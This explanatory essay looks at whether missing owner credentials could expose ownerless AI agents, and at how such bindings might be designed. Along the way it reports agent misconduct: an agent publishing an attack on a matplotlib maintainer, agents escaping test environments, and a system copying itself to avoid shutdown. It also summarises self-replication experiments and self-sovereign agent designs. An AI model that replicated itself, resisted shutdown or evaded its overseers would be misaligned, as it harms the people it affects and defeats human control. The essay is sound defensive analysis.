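# Detecting Ownerless AI Agents by Their Missing Owner Records

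## The argument that a missing owner would give an ownerless agent away

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as browsing, paying or running code, over many steps with little supervision. Most agents act on behalf of a principal, the person or organisation that answers for them. An ownerless agent has no principal, so nobody actually controls it or accepts responsibility for it. An agent can become ownerless if its principal dies or forgets about it, if it copies itself to another machine, or if somebody sets it loose on purpose. One proposal for finding such agents is to require every agent to carry a checkable record of a responsible owner. An agent without the record would then stand out like a car without a number plate.

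A case from February 2026 shows the difficulty the proposal addresses. Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, received a small code change from the account crabby-rathbun on GitHub, the website that hosts the project's code. Willison (2026) judged that the change was clearly AI-generated and that the account was running on OpenClaw, a program for running agents on one's own machine. Scott Shambaugh, a matplotlib maintainer, closed the request to add it. The agent then published a post of about 1,100 words attacking him. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh recounts his attempt to find whoever was running it. From GitHub's data he learned the account's name and the hours it worked, but nothing that led to a person. He asked everyone with an OpenClaw agent to check whether this one was theirs, and to prove it by sending him a unique key and then posting the same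 key from one of the agent's accounts. Six days passed before anyone came forward.

Matplotlib was the agent's counterparty, meaning anyone who deals with an agent, such as a website, a seller, a bank, a cloud provider or another agent. It had no owner binding to consult. An owner binding is a record, checkable by others, that ties an agent to a responsible principal. Shambaugh's key would have supplied about half of one, since whoever posted it would clearly control the account but could stay anonymous. A missing binding is noticed only where somebody asks for one. A checkpoint is a place where somebody can ask, such as a website login, a payment or a server rental. An agent is bound if it presents a valid binding and unbound otherwise, whether or not it has an owner.

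### Identifiers for tracing

Researchers first proposed such records to trace agents to the people behind them. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) suggested three measures to help regulators and the public know who uses agents, and where, why and how: activity logs, real-time monitoring and agent identifiers. An identifier indicates whether an AI agent is involved in an interaction, and may indicate which one. It could be as simple as an extra line in the header of a request to a website. It could also lead to an "agent card" describing the underlying system, the particular agent and the people and companies involved. In one of the paper's examples, a regulator hears that an agent is running financial scams, finds its identifier in the transactions, looks up the card and asks the deployer, the company that runs the agent for its user, to investigate or shut it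 down.

Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, worked the identifier out further. Their ID belongs to one instance of a system, roughly one chat session, as a tail number belongs to one aircraft. It holds a unique string together with attributes such as safety documentation or a history of incidents. They give three hypothetical uses:

- Websites notice an agent spamming forums and report its ID to the deployer, which shuts it down.
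- A user checks another person's agent for a certificate that no attacker has slipped instructions into it.
- Police investigating scam calls follow the IDs of several sub-agents back to the agent that created them, and from there to its user.

Each story begins with an ID that somebody holds. None begins with an ID that is missing.

An agent's ID need not name its owner. Chan and his co-authors thought that attaching a user's identity might suit only high-stakes settings. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) makes its proposal because existing naming systems let a computer locate an agent and confirm that it is valid, but do not tie its actions to a liable human. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, describe something closer to an owner binding. Their "identity binding" means authenticating an identity and then linking it to an agent or its actions. The identity can stay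 private, open only to authorised parties, for instance for legal action. The researchers expect the link to make misuse easier to punish, to make counterparties more willing to deal with agents, and to help courts apply existing law, for example by showing that an agent made a contract on a particular person's behalf. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns similar functions to "traceable identity": verifying who is on the other side, attributing actions afterwards, and supporting intervention when a system malfunctions.

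Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) come closest to using such records for detection. Writing a month after the cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face, which investigators eventually traced to OpenAI's agents, they warned that AIs without a human principal might run themselves on poorly monitored infrastructure to evade detection. They proposed an ID system that ties agents' actions to registered records of their principals. The system still works by tracing, with a harmed party using an agent's identifier to find the responsible person in a registry. An agent with no principal would have no entry, so the system can expose it only if a missing entry counts as a signal, which requires a further argument.

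### The five premises

Spelled out, the argument runs as follows.

1. Legitimate agents nearly all carry an owner binding.
2. Counterparties check for it.
3. Counterparties can tell an agent without a binding from a human or an ordinary script.
4. An ownerless agent cannot obtain a valid binding.
5. Someone acts on the finding.

Therefore a missing binding gives an ownerless agent away, and somebody deals with it.

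The first premise concerns the adoption of IDs by legitimate agents, meaning those whose principals would answer for them if asked. *IDs for AI Systems* suggests several ways to encourage this, such as governments requiring banks to ask for IDs on large transactions and websites slowing down visitors that present none. Chan and colleagues cite HTTPS, the standard for encrypted web connections, as a precedent because it became the norm without central enforcement, through pressure from browsers, search engines and others. People who run agents on their own hardware have no deployer to issue an ID, so they would need a simple way to get one. The model for this is Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that gives websites HTTPS certificates automatically and free of charge.

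Chan and colleagues suggested in *Visibility into AI Agents* that the providers of tools and services could check for identifiers, because agents need what they provide to get anything done. For example, a financial institution could restrict agents that lack an identifier from a trusted deployer. Hadfield and colleagues make the check optional and scale it to the risk, so a counterparty may ignore identity, confirm only that an identifier exists, or ask for details from the agent's profile. Hadfield and colleagues compare this with the rules for people, who need identification to open a bank account but not to pay in cash.

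The third premise is that the counterparty knows it is dealing with an agent. A missing record means nothing without that knowledge, because humans and the ordinary scripts that fetch web pages have no agent binding either. An agent can click through a website as a person would and never use the interface where the site asks agents for identifiers. Chan and colleagues suggested CAPTCHA-like tests to tell agents from humans, or proof of human identity for high-risk actions, but noted that agents might forge or steal the documents. Doubt can remain even when there is a public record of activity, as in the matplotlib case. After studying the account's behaviour and its operator's later statement, Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack on its own, a 20% chance that its operator directed it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an agent.

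The fourth premise requires that an ownerless agent fail if it tries to get a binding by registering itself. The security architecture *SAGA* (2025) prevents self-registration by letting only users register agents. An agent might also steal, borrow or inherit an existing binding. Chan and colleagues note that users may hesitate to lend an ID, since the borrower could do lasting damage to the ID's reputation. They add that someone with an ID could buy goods and pass them on, as adults buy alcohol for minors, and that this seems difficult to track or prevent.

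Someone then has to act. In the scam and shutdown examples above, people who notice a problem notify the deployer, who steps in. With an ownerless agent there may be nobody to notify, so it falls to the counterparty to refuse service or to the computer's owner to switch the agent off. *Visibility into AI Agents* ends by cautioning more generally that visibility is not enough by itself, because the people whom agents harm may have no power to intervene.

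The conclusion needs all five premises because each rules out a different way for the scheme to fail. As an invented example, suppose that 100 of 1,000,000 agent sessions a day are ownerless, and that each of the last four premises holds in four cases out of five. Counterparties then check 80 of the 100 ownerless sessions, recognise 64 of them as agents, find no binding on 51 and act on 41. Because the shares multiply, the result is zero if any one premise fails completely. If nobody checks, for example, the scheme catches no ownerless agents, however hard a binding is to forge.

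Adoption affects how many owned sessions arrive without a binding, but not how many ownerless sessions do. If one in ten of the 999,900 owned sessions is unbound, checkpoints face 99,990 unbound sessions that have an owner and at most 100 that do not, so a missing record no longer distinguishes ownerless agents from owned ones.

### Having no binding and having no owner

The argument infers from a missing owner record that nobody controls the agent and would answer for it. A counterparty can look up a record instantly, but it can't see what people are doing, which determines whether the agent has such an owner. An agent can have an owner record after everyone has stopped controlling it, or have no record while someone still controls it and would answer for it.

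An agent can have an owner even when no record links the two. The Decoder reported that the person who ran crabby-rathbun came forward anonymously in mid-February and described the agent as a social experiment. This person had set it up on a virtual machine with its own accounts, sent it replies of five to ten words, and switched between models from several providers so that no one company saw everything it was doing. The agent had little supervision, but it had a principal the whole time. Companies create the same situation by accident. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "principal attribution failure" for cases where an organisation has identified the agent at fault but cannot connect it to an accountable principal. This happens because several people share one set of credentials, because nobody logged which of the agent's users gave it the task, or because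 the identity system never linked agents to people.

An agent can also have a binding but no owner. The industry group NHIMG, in *AI agent registration is not runtime authorization*, describes an agent that keeps using valid credentials after its owner has left. If nobody takes over the agent, its record still passes verification but names someone who no longer controls it. Self-replication, in which an agent sets up a working copy of itself on another machine, can have a similar result. Under the *SAGA* rules, the copy cannot register, but it inherits its parent's identity and keys, so it can do whatever the parent's permissions allow.

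The detection argument expects the remaining two combinations, agents with both an owner and a binding and agents with neither. China's national agent-identity layer, the subject of *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), is an example of the first. A person verifies their identity once, then registers each agent's public key and accepts a credential linking the two, without giving a legal name to every website the agent visits. The clearest description of an agent with neither owner nor binding is still a forecast. Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional and calls there for persistent agent identities, expects "self-sovereign" agents that pay for their own computing power and whose model files sit in no single place where a human could shut them down.

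| | Presents a binding | Presents no binding |
|---|---|---|
| **Has an owner** | An agent whose verified owner registered it in China's identity layer | crabby-rathbun, whose operator stayed hidden for six days |
| **Has no owner** | An agent still using valid credentials after its owner left, with nobody taking it over | A self-sovereign agent of the kind Ball expects, never registered |

A checkpoint can detect only whether an agent carries a binding (the column), but the detection argument depends on inferring whether the agent is legitimate or ownerless (the row). That inference relies on two of the cells being almost empty. The argument assumes that nearly all legitimate agents carry a binding, which leaves few in the top right cell, and that ownerless agents cannot obtain one, which empties the bottom left.

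The rival method is behaviour-based detection, which finds agents by traces of what they do and ignores what they declare. For example, *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) presents Agent Detector, an open-source program that looks for undeclared agents on company computers. It sends nothing over the network. It reads records Windows already keeps, such as the list of running processes, the open connections and the recently looked-up internet addresses, and combines several signals that would each be ambiguous alone. It also aims to catch agents that are not products, such as a short script that calls an AI model.

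Shambaugh did something like this by hand. He used GitHub's activity data to reconstruct a 59-hour stretch in which the account worked at regular intervals day and night. The attack on him was published eight hours into it. He took this timeline as good evidence that an agent was acting autonomously. Making it required no registration and no cooperation from whoever ran the account. But it did not show whether anyone was running the account, and he learned that only when the operator came forward.

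## Deciding which agents you are looking for

How an agent became ownerless usually determines whether it ever had an owner binding. If someone registers an agent and then leaves the company, the binding may keep passing checks for months. If an agent copies itself onto a stranger's computer, nobody is there to issue a binding for the copy. A search for missing bindings would miss the first agent but might find the copy, so the search's designer has to decide which agents it should find.

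Four kinds of agent can be ownerless, and a fifth only looks ownerless because its owner stays hidden. The kinds can overlap. For example, someone might release an agent that then copies itself.

| Kind of agent | Who could have issued a binding | Would a checkpoint see one? |
|---|---|---|
| **Abandoned:** still running after its principal left, died or forgot it | The former principal or their employer | Probably, until it expires or someone cancels it |
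| **Escaped:** acting outside what its principal allowed | The principal, who still exists | Yes, if the principal issued one and the agent presents it |
| **Released:** started by someone who then gave up control | The person who released it | Probably not, since that person may not want to be found |
| **Self-replicated:** a copy that an agent made on another machine | Nobody, for the copy itself | Only if the copy reuses its parent's |
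| **Hidden owner:** run by someone who conceals it | The hidden owner | Probably not, for the same reason as a released agent |

### Abandoned and escaped agents

An abandoned agent usually starts out as a legitimate one, so it may still hold a valid binding. Suppose that 60 of the 100 ownerless sessions in the invented daily population of 1,000,000 come from abandoned agents with valid bindings. A search for missing bindings can then find at most 40 of the 100, even if every counterparty checks and nobody forges anything. The 60 is made up, but any number of these sessions would lower the maximum. The search would work better on agents abandoned before the scheme began, because they would never have had a binding.

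An abandoned agent keeps running on someone else's money. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observe in *Self-Sovereign Agent* that today's agents typically depend on a human sponsor for accounts, computing power and means of payment. Anyone who can stop the program or revoke its credentials can end such an agent. The signs of abandonment are therefore mostly administrative, such as a subscription that still renews or a login belonging to someone who has left. An employer or a service provider can see these signs, but a website the agent visits can't.

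An escaped agent still has a principal. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes cybersecurity tests in which it told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, when a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. Afterwards, everyone could tell whose agent it was. The same was true of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, once investigators had traced them to OpenAI. Such an agent becomes ownerless only if it moves somewhere its principal can't reach, or if its principal refuses to take responsibility for it.

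If an escaped agent had a binding, a harmed website could use it to find the responsible company, as Chan and colleagues intended. A missing binding would be much less informative, because the agent might have one and fail to present it, or might never have had one. Companies may not register agents that they expect to keep inside a test environment.

The principal's own logs are often a better place to look, since many escaped agents never leave its computers and so may never pass through an outside checkpoint. The podcast host Robert Wiblin reports that METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, concluded in 2026 that agents may already be able to run small unsanctioned deployments inside AI companies.

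### Agents released on purpose

Somebody could also start an agent, give it a way to earn money and then let go of it. Qu and colleagues give a detailed account of what such an agent would need. They define a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that keeps itself running by acquiring and allocating resources, and that plans, decides and acts through digital interfaces without continuing human participation. It has four properties:

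- **Operational independence.** The agent uses tools, runs programs and deals with online services without real-time human oversight.
- **Resource autonomy.** It obtains, manages and spends enough money, computing credit or paid services to keep going without a fixed human sponsor.
- **Persistence.** It can move, copy or restart itself on different infrastructure, so no single actor can easily shut it down.
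- **Adaptive capability.** It changes its behaviour, strategies or tools to keep performing when conditions change.

Qu and colleagues treat self-sovereignty as a matter of degree, with four levels:

1. **Tool-assisted agents** carry out tasks of many steps, but a human sponsor pays for everything and can easily stop them.
2. **Economically self-sustained agents** hold and spend their own money and expect to cover their costs. They still depend on one host or account, so closing it can stop them however much money they have.
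3. **Replication-persistent agents** rent new servers, transfer their keys, policies and memory, and carry on there. Shutting down one copy no longer ends the line of copies.
4. **Fully self-sovereign agents** also revise their own strategies and code, test the changes and deploy them, which lets them cope when platforms change their rules.

Two inequalities mark the steps to the second and third levels. An agent reaches the second when

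E[R] ≥ C(inference) + C(tools) + C(cloud) + C(transactions) + C(retries),

where E[R] is the revenue it expects over some period, such as a week, and the terms on the right are what it spends over the same period on running the model, on outside tools, on servers, on payment fees and on failed attempts. The third level becomes practical when the rate at which the agent starts new copies exceeds the rate at which others take them down:

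λ(spawn) > λ(takedown).

Qu and colleagues cite figures that suggest the first condition might be close to being met. One developer reported that his agent wrote more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 within a week. The AI company MiniMax says its model costs about $1 an hour to run in some configurations, or $168 for a week of continuous use. At that rate, the agent would have $32 left for any costs the hourly figure omits. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different systems and from people with a stake in them. One good week also doesn't show that an agent can earn steadily.

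Agents have done badly at harder work. Qu and colleagues cite the Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance projects, in which a leading agent completed 2.5% of the projects to an acceptable standard. That result dates from 2025, so it is a weak guide to what newer agents could earn. In April 2026, Qu and colleagues accepted that economic difficulty was part of the reason no fully self-sovereign agent existed yet. They expect it to delay such agents but not prevent them, because an agent needs to make a profit only in one narrow kind of work, or only some of the time. Partial versions already exist, including Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own social-media account and cryptocurrency wallet, and the experiment Spore.fun. Most of them rely on a single source of income, typically issuing novelty cryptocurrencies.

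A self-sovereign agent is not necessarily ownerless. Qu and colleagues describe three ways of dividing the money between a developer and the agent's copies. If the copies all share one wallet with the developer, the developer can cut off their funding by withdrawing the money, and so still controls the agent. If each copy has a private wallet and pays part of its surplus into a shared one, the developer profits but can't stop a copy by emptying the shared wallet. If each copy keeps everything it earns, the developer has neither control nor income. Qu and colleagues expect the two arrangements that pay the developer to appear first. If so, the earliest self-sovereign agents would probably have a beneficiary, whom investigators could look for by tracing payments.

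An agent can also be ownerless at only the first level of self-sovereignty, such as one that runs on a dead person's credit card and can't pay its own way. Self-sovereignty describes whether an agent needs a principal, and ownerlessness describes whether it has one. The distinction matters for detection because a first-level agent may disappear when a bank cancels a card, whereas a third-level agent would disappear only if it lost copies faster than it could replace them.

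Whoever releases an agent could register it first, but many would have reason not to, because a binding would make them easy to sue. Qu and colleagues add that some people will release agents out of ideology, curiosity or malice, and that legal risk may not deter them when releasing an agent costs little. Searching for missing bindings therefore suits deliberately released agents better than abandoned ones. Released agents also have to keep buying model access and server time, which gives sellers a chance to ask for a binding.

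### Agents that copy themselves

When an agent copies itself onto a machine without the machine's owner knowing, the copy has no principal to register it. It may still carry its parent's keys and pass as the parent, as it could under the *SAGA* rules. If it has no keys, it should appear at a checkpoint as an unbound agent. How much a detection scheme should account for such copies depends on whether agents can make them, whether they would do so without instructions, and whether either happens outside a laboratory.

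Evidence that AI systems can replicate themselves has grown since 2025. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai tested 32 systems, each combining a different language model with the same general-purpose program for using a computer's command line. They told each system to replicate itself onto a device it had access to, without giving it a procedure, and ran ten trials. A trial succeeded only if the copy ran, answered queries and no longer depended on the original. Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded. The success rate was 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters (the learned numbers that make up a model) and 70% for one with 123 billion.

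Pan and colleagues mainly used models whose weights (the files containing the learned numbers) anyone can download. A system that calls a company's model over the internet can copy only the program around the model, so if the company switches off its server, the original and the copy both stop. The target devices in these trials were containers (isolated software environments) on a physical server that the researchers had prepared. The trials therefore measured whether a system could install and start itself somewhere new, which is easier than finding and taking over an unfamiliar machine. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, separately tested the component skills of self-replication and found that none of seven frontier models could do them all.

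Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, made the task harder in May 2026. Its agents had to break into a deliberately vulnerable machine on a network and start a copy there, with the model weights, instructions and harness (the program that lets a model use tools).

| Model doing the work | Weights it copied | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen's | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen's | 33% |
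| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own | 6–19% |

The highest figure, 81%, measures how often a strong model could set up a weaker one. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on their own servers, so those models installed Qwen, a family of models with downloadable weights, instead of copying themselves. Qwen would then have to make the next copy, at its own success rate.

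Palisade Research reports that a successful copy can go on to a new target. If attempts are independent and each succeeds a third of the time, a copy needs three attempts on average to make another. At success rates of 6–19%, it needs between about five and 17. The number of copies rises only if the average copy survives long enough to make more attempts than that, which is equivalent to the condition for Qu and colleagues' third level. Real machines would usually be harder targets than ones with deliberately planted weaknesses, so a copy would need more attempts. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, experts outside the project called the reality less dramatic than the science-fiction version.

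Other groups have built similar systems. In *Import AI 467*, Clark describes a laboratory prototype that runs its AI model on computers it has already compromised.

The most recent evidence concerns much cheaper hardware. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports experiments at Anthropic on whether agents could spread across internet-connected household devices such as smart ovens and television boxes. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, a larger model with downloadable weights, and stronger models completed the whole sequence in simplified tests. According to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, the researchers had removed some of the security steps.

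According to the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻, in *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), GLM-5.2 had to spread a model across eight cloud servers on an isolated network. It reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the fifth. As in Palisade Research's highest result, the model doing the work spread a different model. The one GLM-5.2 spread had 8 billion parameters, well within the size range that Zhou and Freeman found unreliable at doing the whole job.

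Separate experiments used the household devices. Zhou and Freeman report that a model with 9 billion parameters got an AI model running on eight of nine types of hardware. 华尔街见闻 reports that in another test, the researchers themselves split a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 television boxes costing $55 each. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, so a reply of 500 tokens would take about 21 minutes.

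Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator on such devices to spread slowly, with the number of copies doubling over days, but to be hard to shut down because there is no central place to switch it off. If the number doubled every three days and nobody removed any copies, one copy would become about 1,000 in a month. They also expect small models to match GLM-5.2's success in simplified tests by the end of 2026, provided small models keep improving at their historical rate.

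Almost all of this evidence concerns the ability to replicate. Palisade Research and Pan and colleagues told their agents to replicate, and Live Science stresses that Palisade Research's systems did not decide to do so on their own. The one exception is a scenario in which Pan and colleagues had a system learn, while working on an unrelated task, that people intended to shut it down. They report cases in which it then copied itself without explicit instructions. This suggests that a threat of shutdown can be enough to prompt replication in a scenario built to test for it, but it doesn't show how often an agent in ordinary use would do the same. In another of their scenarios, the researchers instructed the system to avoid shutdown, so its success is again evidence of ability.

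A model's lack of inclination to replicate is only partly reassuring, because a person can instruct it to. Fewer agents would replicate by accident if models were reluctant, but someone who wanted a replicating agent would choose a model that complied. None of these experiments recorded an agent replicating outside a test environment.

A replicating agent would also leave different traces from a released agent that rents its servers. If it runs on machines it has taken over, it never has to buy computing power from a seller who might ask for a binding. The owners of those machines would be best placed to notice it, since they might see large downloads or a processor that is always busy, but someone whose television box has slowed down is unlikely to suspect an AI agent.

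### An agent whose owner stays hidden

The agent that attacked Shambaugh called itself MJ Rathbun. While its operator kept quiet, it looked from outside as if nobody was running it. Shambaugh described it as an agent "of unknown ownership". The operator's anonymous statement and Shambaugh's analysis of that statement show how an agent that has an owner can look ownerless.

The operator wanted to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software, so they told it to find bugs in open-source projects, fix them and submit the changes. Willison notes that the agent's proposed change to matplotlib answered a request for a minor speed improvement that the project had labelled as suitable for newcomers. The operator also had the agent set its own reminders to find projects and answer comments, and asked it to keep a blog so they could read about its work without receiving messages. When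 it reported that someone had mentioned it, they usually told it to respond without asking them.

The operator said they neither ordered the attack on Shambaugh nor read it before the agent published it. When the agent reported the negative reaction, they told it only to "act more professional". They gave no reason for leaving it running for another six days.

They also published the file that defined the agent's personality, which OpenClaw calls the agent's "soul". It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and instructed it not to stand down if it was right, though it also contained a rule against being unpleasant. The file invited the agent to rewrite it, and the operator said they did not know when some of the more combative lines had appeared. Shambaugh suspects that the operator supplied some of these lines and the agent added others.

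This account is hard to verify. Shambaugh points out that the operator could have invented both the statement and the file, that nobody outside has logs of the agent's activity beyond GitHub, and that the operator could have sent the agent messages throughout the 59 hours it was active. The statement does contain spelling mistakes and curly apostrophes, whereas the agent's posts use straight ones, which suggests that a different writer produced it. A cryptocurrency named after the agent also appeared an hour or two after the story began to spread. Shambaugh thinks opportunistic outsiders probably created it, though an investigator might have thought the agent was raising its own funds.

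After Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, its GitHub account became inactive, which suggests that the operator could control the agent. While the operator stayed silent, Shambaugh had no way to know this and nobody to complain to. Even now, he can't hold a named person responsible.

A binding requirement might not have helped him. The operator could have obtained a binding but had gone to some trouble to stay hidden, and might well have gone without one. A checkpoint would then find the same missing record as it would for a released agent or a replicated copy. It could refuse all three, but somebody could only tell which it had refused from evidence of a human at work, such as a payment, an instruction or a reaction to publicity.

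Publicity worked here because the agent had an owner who could read about the case and respond. If it had been ownerless, the first six days would have looked the same, but nobody would have responded afterward either. Anyone who wants to treat silence as evidence that an agent has no owner has to decide how long to wait and how widely to ask.

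## Issuing an owner binding whose absence means something

Shambaugh couldn't know how long a hidden owner might stay silent. An owner binding can fix that period in advance if it has an expiry date and only a living principal can renew it. Once the date passes without a renewal, the agent becomes unbound, and any counterparty that asks for its record can notice. Issuing and using such a binding takes six steps:

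1. An issuer, such as a bank, an employer or a government registry, verifies the principal.
2. The issuer signs a credential that links the principal to the agent.
3. The agent passes part of its authority to any sub-agents it starts.
4. The agent presents its credential at a checkpoint.
5. The counterparty checks the signatures and finds out whether the issuer has cancelled the credential.
6. The principal renews the credential or lets it lapse.

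A signature can show that a credential is genuine, but whether a missing credential is evidence about ownership depends on how carefully the issuer checks for a responsible person, both when it first issues the credential and at each renewal.

### Verifying the principal and signing the credential

Chan and colleagues point out that some online services know their users only by a pseudonym. A pseudonym isn't enough for an owner binding, because an agent can open an email account and choose a username. The issuer needs evidence that an agent would struggle to produce, such as a passport check or a company's registration. The principal must also agree to answer for this particular agent. When an agent is used at work, Chan and colleagues suggest that the employee who uses it, the managers who review its actions and the company might each bear some responsibility. A credential could list all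 of them, provided that one is assigned to renew it.

An issuer that skips the checks can make matters worse. TRUSTe, later TrustArc, certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. Chan and colleagues cite a finding that websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without one. A certificate that is easy to get is most useful to websites that have trouble earning trust in other ways. A careless issuer of owner bindings would probably attract ownerless agents for the same reason.

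Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, describe credentials in terms of an issuer who signs the credential, a holder who keeps it and a verifier who checks it. The agent's software creates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a public key, which it can give to anyone. Anyone with the public key can check a signature made with the private key but can't forge one. The issuer uses its own private key to sign a statement that whoever holds the agent's private key acts for a certain principal until a certain date. When the agent later signs a request, the counterparty can confirm that the request came from the agent in the statement. A thief who copied the statement could pass this check only by also taking the agent's private key.

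Having a pair of keys doesn't prove that an agent has an owner. Ramil and colleagues give each agent a decentralised identifier, which software can create from a public key without a central registry. They consider this better suited to agents that people copy and retire at machine speed, across platforms that share no registry. But an ownerless agent could create such an identifier too, and they assume that attackers can register valid ones, so they add a separate, time-limited layer that ties the agent's actions to a human. A checkpoint meant to detect ownerless agents therefore has to require that layer.

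### A purchasing agent and its two sub-agents

Suppose a catering firm uses an agent to buy kitchen equipment. On 1 March the firm's bank verifies the firm and the manager responsible for the agent, then issues a credential that lasts 90 days. On 10 April the agent starts two sub-agents, one to ask sellers for quotes on a mixer and one to order it.

| | Purchasing agent | Quote sub-agent | Order sub-agent |
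|---|---|---|---|
| **Signer** | The bank | The purchasing agent | The purchasing agent |
| **Principal** | The firm and its manager, under a reference number that only the bank can look up | The same, through the purchasing agent's credential | The same, through the purchasing agent's credential |
| **Authority** | Request quotes and buy kitchen equipment, up to $5,000 in total | Request quotes for mixers | Buy one mixer from one named seller, up to $1,200 |
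| **Valid until** | 30 May | 6 p.m. on 10 April | 6 p.m. on 11 April |

A seller that receives the order sub-agent's request also receives that sub-agent's credential and the purchasing agent's. It checks three signatures: the sub-agent's on the request, the purchasing agent's on the sub-agent's credential, and the bank's on the purchasing agent's credential. It then compares the two credentials, because a sub-agent's authority must fall within its parent's and must not outlast it:

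authority(sub-agent) ⊆ authority(parent), and expiry(sub-agent) ≤ expiry(parent).

Finally, the seller asks the bank whether anyone has cancelled the purchasing agent's credential.

The seller learns from the quote sub-agent that a business known to the bank wants a price for a mixer by 6 p.m., but not which business. It learns from the order sub-agent that it can charge up to $1,200. The seller also needs a delivery address, so the firm will probably have to identify itself when it orders, which means hiding the owner matters mostly before a sale.

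The seller has to see the $5,000 limit to confirm that $1,200 falls within it, and few buyers want a seller to know their budget. The bank could avoid this by issuing the sub-agents' credentials itself and comparing the limits privately, but it would then have to respond every time an agent started a sub-agent. The seller also can't tell whether the purchasing agent is staying within its total. If the purchasing agent started ten order sub-agents, each with a limit of $1,200, every credential would pass, although together they could spend $12,000. Somebody who sees all the orders, such as the bank that pays for them, has to add up the spending.

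The tokens many websites use today don't supply this chain. They follow OAuth, a standard that lets one service act on a user's account at another without knowing the password. Chan and colleagues note that an OAuth token works with a single service, so it can't link an agent's activity across counterparties or link sub-agents to the agent that created them.

The chain also limits how long a forgotten sub-agent can stay bound. If the firm closed on 12 April, both sub-agents' credentials would already have lapsed. The purchasing agent could keep starting new sub-agents, but their credentials would all expire by 30 May.

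### Binding the model, the running instance or the account

An issuer could tie a credential to the AI model by including a fingerprint, a short code computed from the model's files that changes if anyone alters them. Ramil and colleagues combine this with checks on the agent's behaviour to catch an operator who registers one model and then secretly switches to another. But a fingerprint is a poor way to identify an owner, because thousands of people may run agents on the same model. A principal who moved an agent to a newer model would also need a new credential, even though the owner hadn't changed.

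The issuer could instead bind an owner to each running instance, which has its own history, memory and tools. Chan and colleagues favour identifying instances because two instances of one system can serve different users and behave differently. Binding each instance gives an investigator the most precise trace after something goes wrong. But an instance may last only a few minutes, so no person could approve a renewal for each one.

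An account lasts longer, and a single renewal covers every agent that uses it, which is convenient but can hide abandoned agents. If a company runs 200 agents on one account and has forgotten 12 of them, renewing the account keeps those 12 bound too.

The most useful unit for finding abandoned agents is probably whatever the principal thinks of as one agent. In the example, the manager would renew the purchasing agent's credential, and its sub-agents would draw their authority from that credential. The company with 200 agents would have to confirm each one separately, which takes longer but makes somebody ask what the 12 forgotten ones are for.

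Existing standards don't always make the distinction clear. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (2026), Flanagan reports on the November 2026 meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Participants discussed whether the identifiers OAuth gives to client software refer to the software or to one running instance of it. Flanagan writes that the field has not always been precise about this.

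### Who can look up the owner

The bank's reference number is an owner record that only some people can open. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the owner's identity and reveal it when a counterparty needs it, much as internet providers can share customer information during a criminal investigation. They warn that reducing anonymity could expose people to harassment and discourage whistleblowers.

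Flanagan adds that an agent's instructions can reveal more than ordinary browsing does. An instruction to find a cheap flight that suits a medical condition and gets the traveller to a job interview without their employer knowing would reveal much more than a visit to an airline's website. She is especially worried about identifiers that let different services link one person's activities, which can happen even when the person's name is hidden. In the catering example, two sellers who compared credentials would find the same purchasing agent behind both requests, even if neither could name the firm. If the bank issued a separate credential for each seller, the requests would be harder to link.

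Keeping the owner's name private need not weaken detection. A checkpoint looking for ownerless agents needs to know that an issuer has confirmed a living principal, and Chan and colleagues note that a binding can reveal as little as the fact that a real person is responsible. Publishing names could make detection harder by driving people away from the scheme. In the invented population, if the owners of 1% of the 999,900 owned sessions went without a binding to protect their privacy, there would be 9,999 more unbound sessions a day, about 100 times the number of ownerless ones.

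Someone harmed by the agent can't contact the owner directly and must persuade the intermediary to open the record. Chan and colleagues don't settle who should be able to make such a request, or on what grounds.

### How expiry reveals an abandoned agent

An issuer can cancel a credential early by adding it to a public list that counterparties check before accepting credentials. Cancellation works well when a principal retires an agent or discovers a theft. It does little about abandoned agents, because a principal who has died or forgotten an agent won't ask the issuer to cancel anything. Expiry works even if nobody notices the problem, because the credential becomes invalid unless somebody renews it.

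If the principal abandons an agent at a random moment, the agent's credential has half its validity period left on average. A 90-day credential would therefore remain valid for another 45 days on average and 90 at most. The average would be longer if employees tended to renew everything just before leaving a job, and shorter if people tended to give up on an agent when a renewal reminder arrived.

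The delay determines how many abandoned agents a search for missing bindings can find. In the earlier example, 60 of the 100 daily ownerless sessions came from abandoned agents with valid bindings, so the search could find at most 40. If bindings were valid for 90 days, principals abandoned agents at a steady rate, and each agent ran for a year afterwards, an agent would stay bound for an average of 45 of those 365 days. On a typical day, about 7 of the 60 sessions would still have a valid binding, and the search could find up to 93 of the 100.

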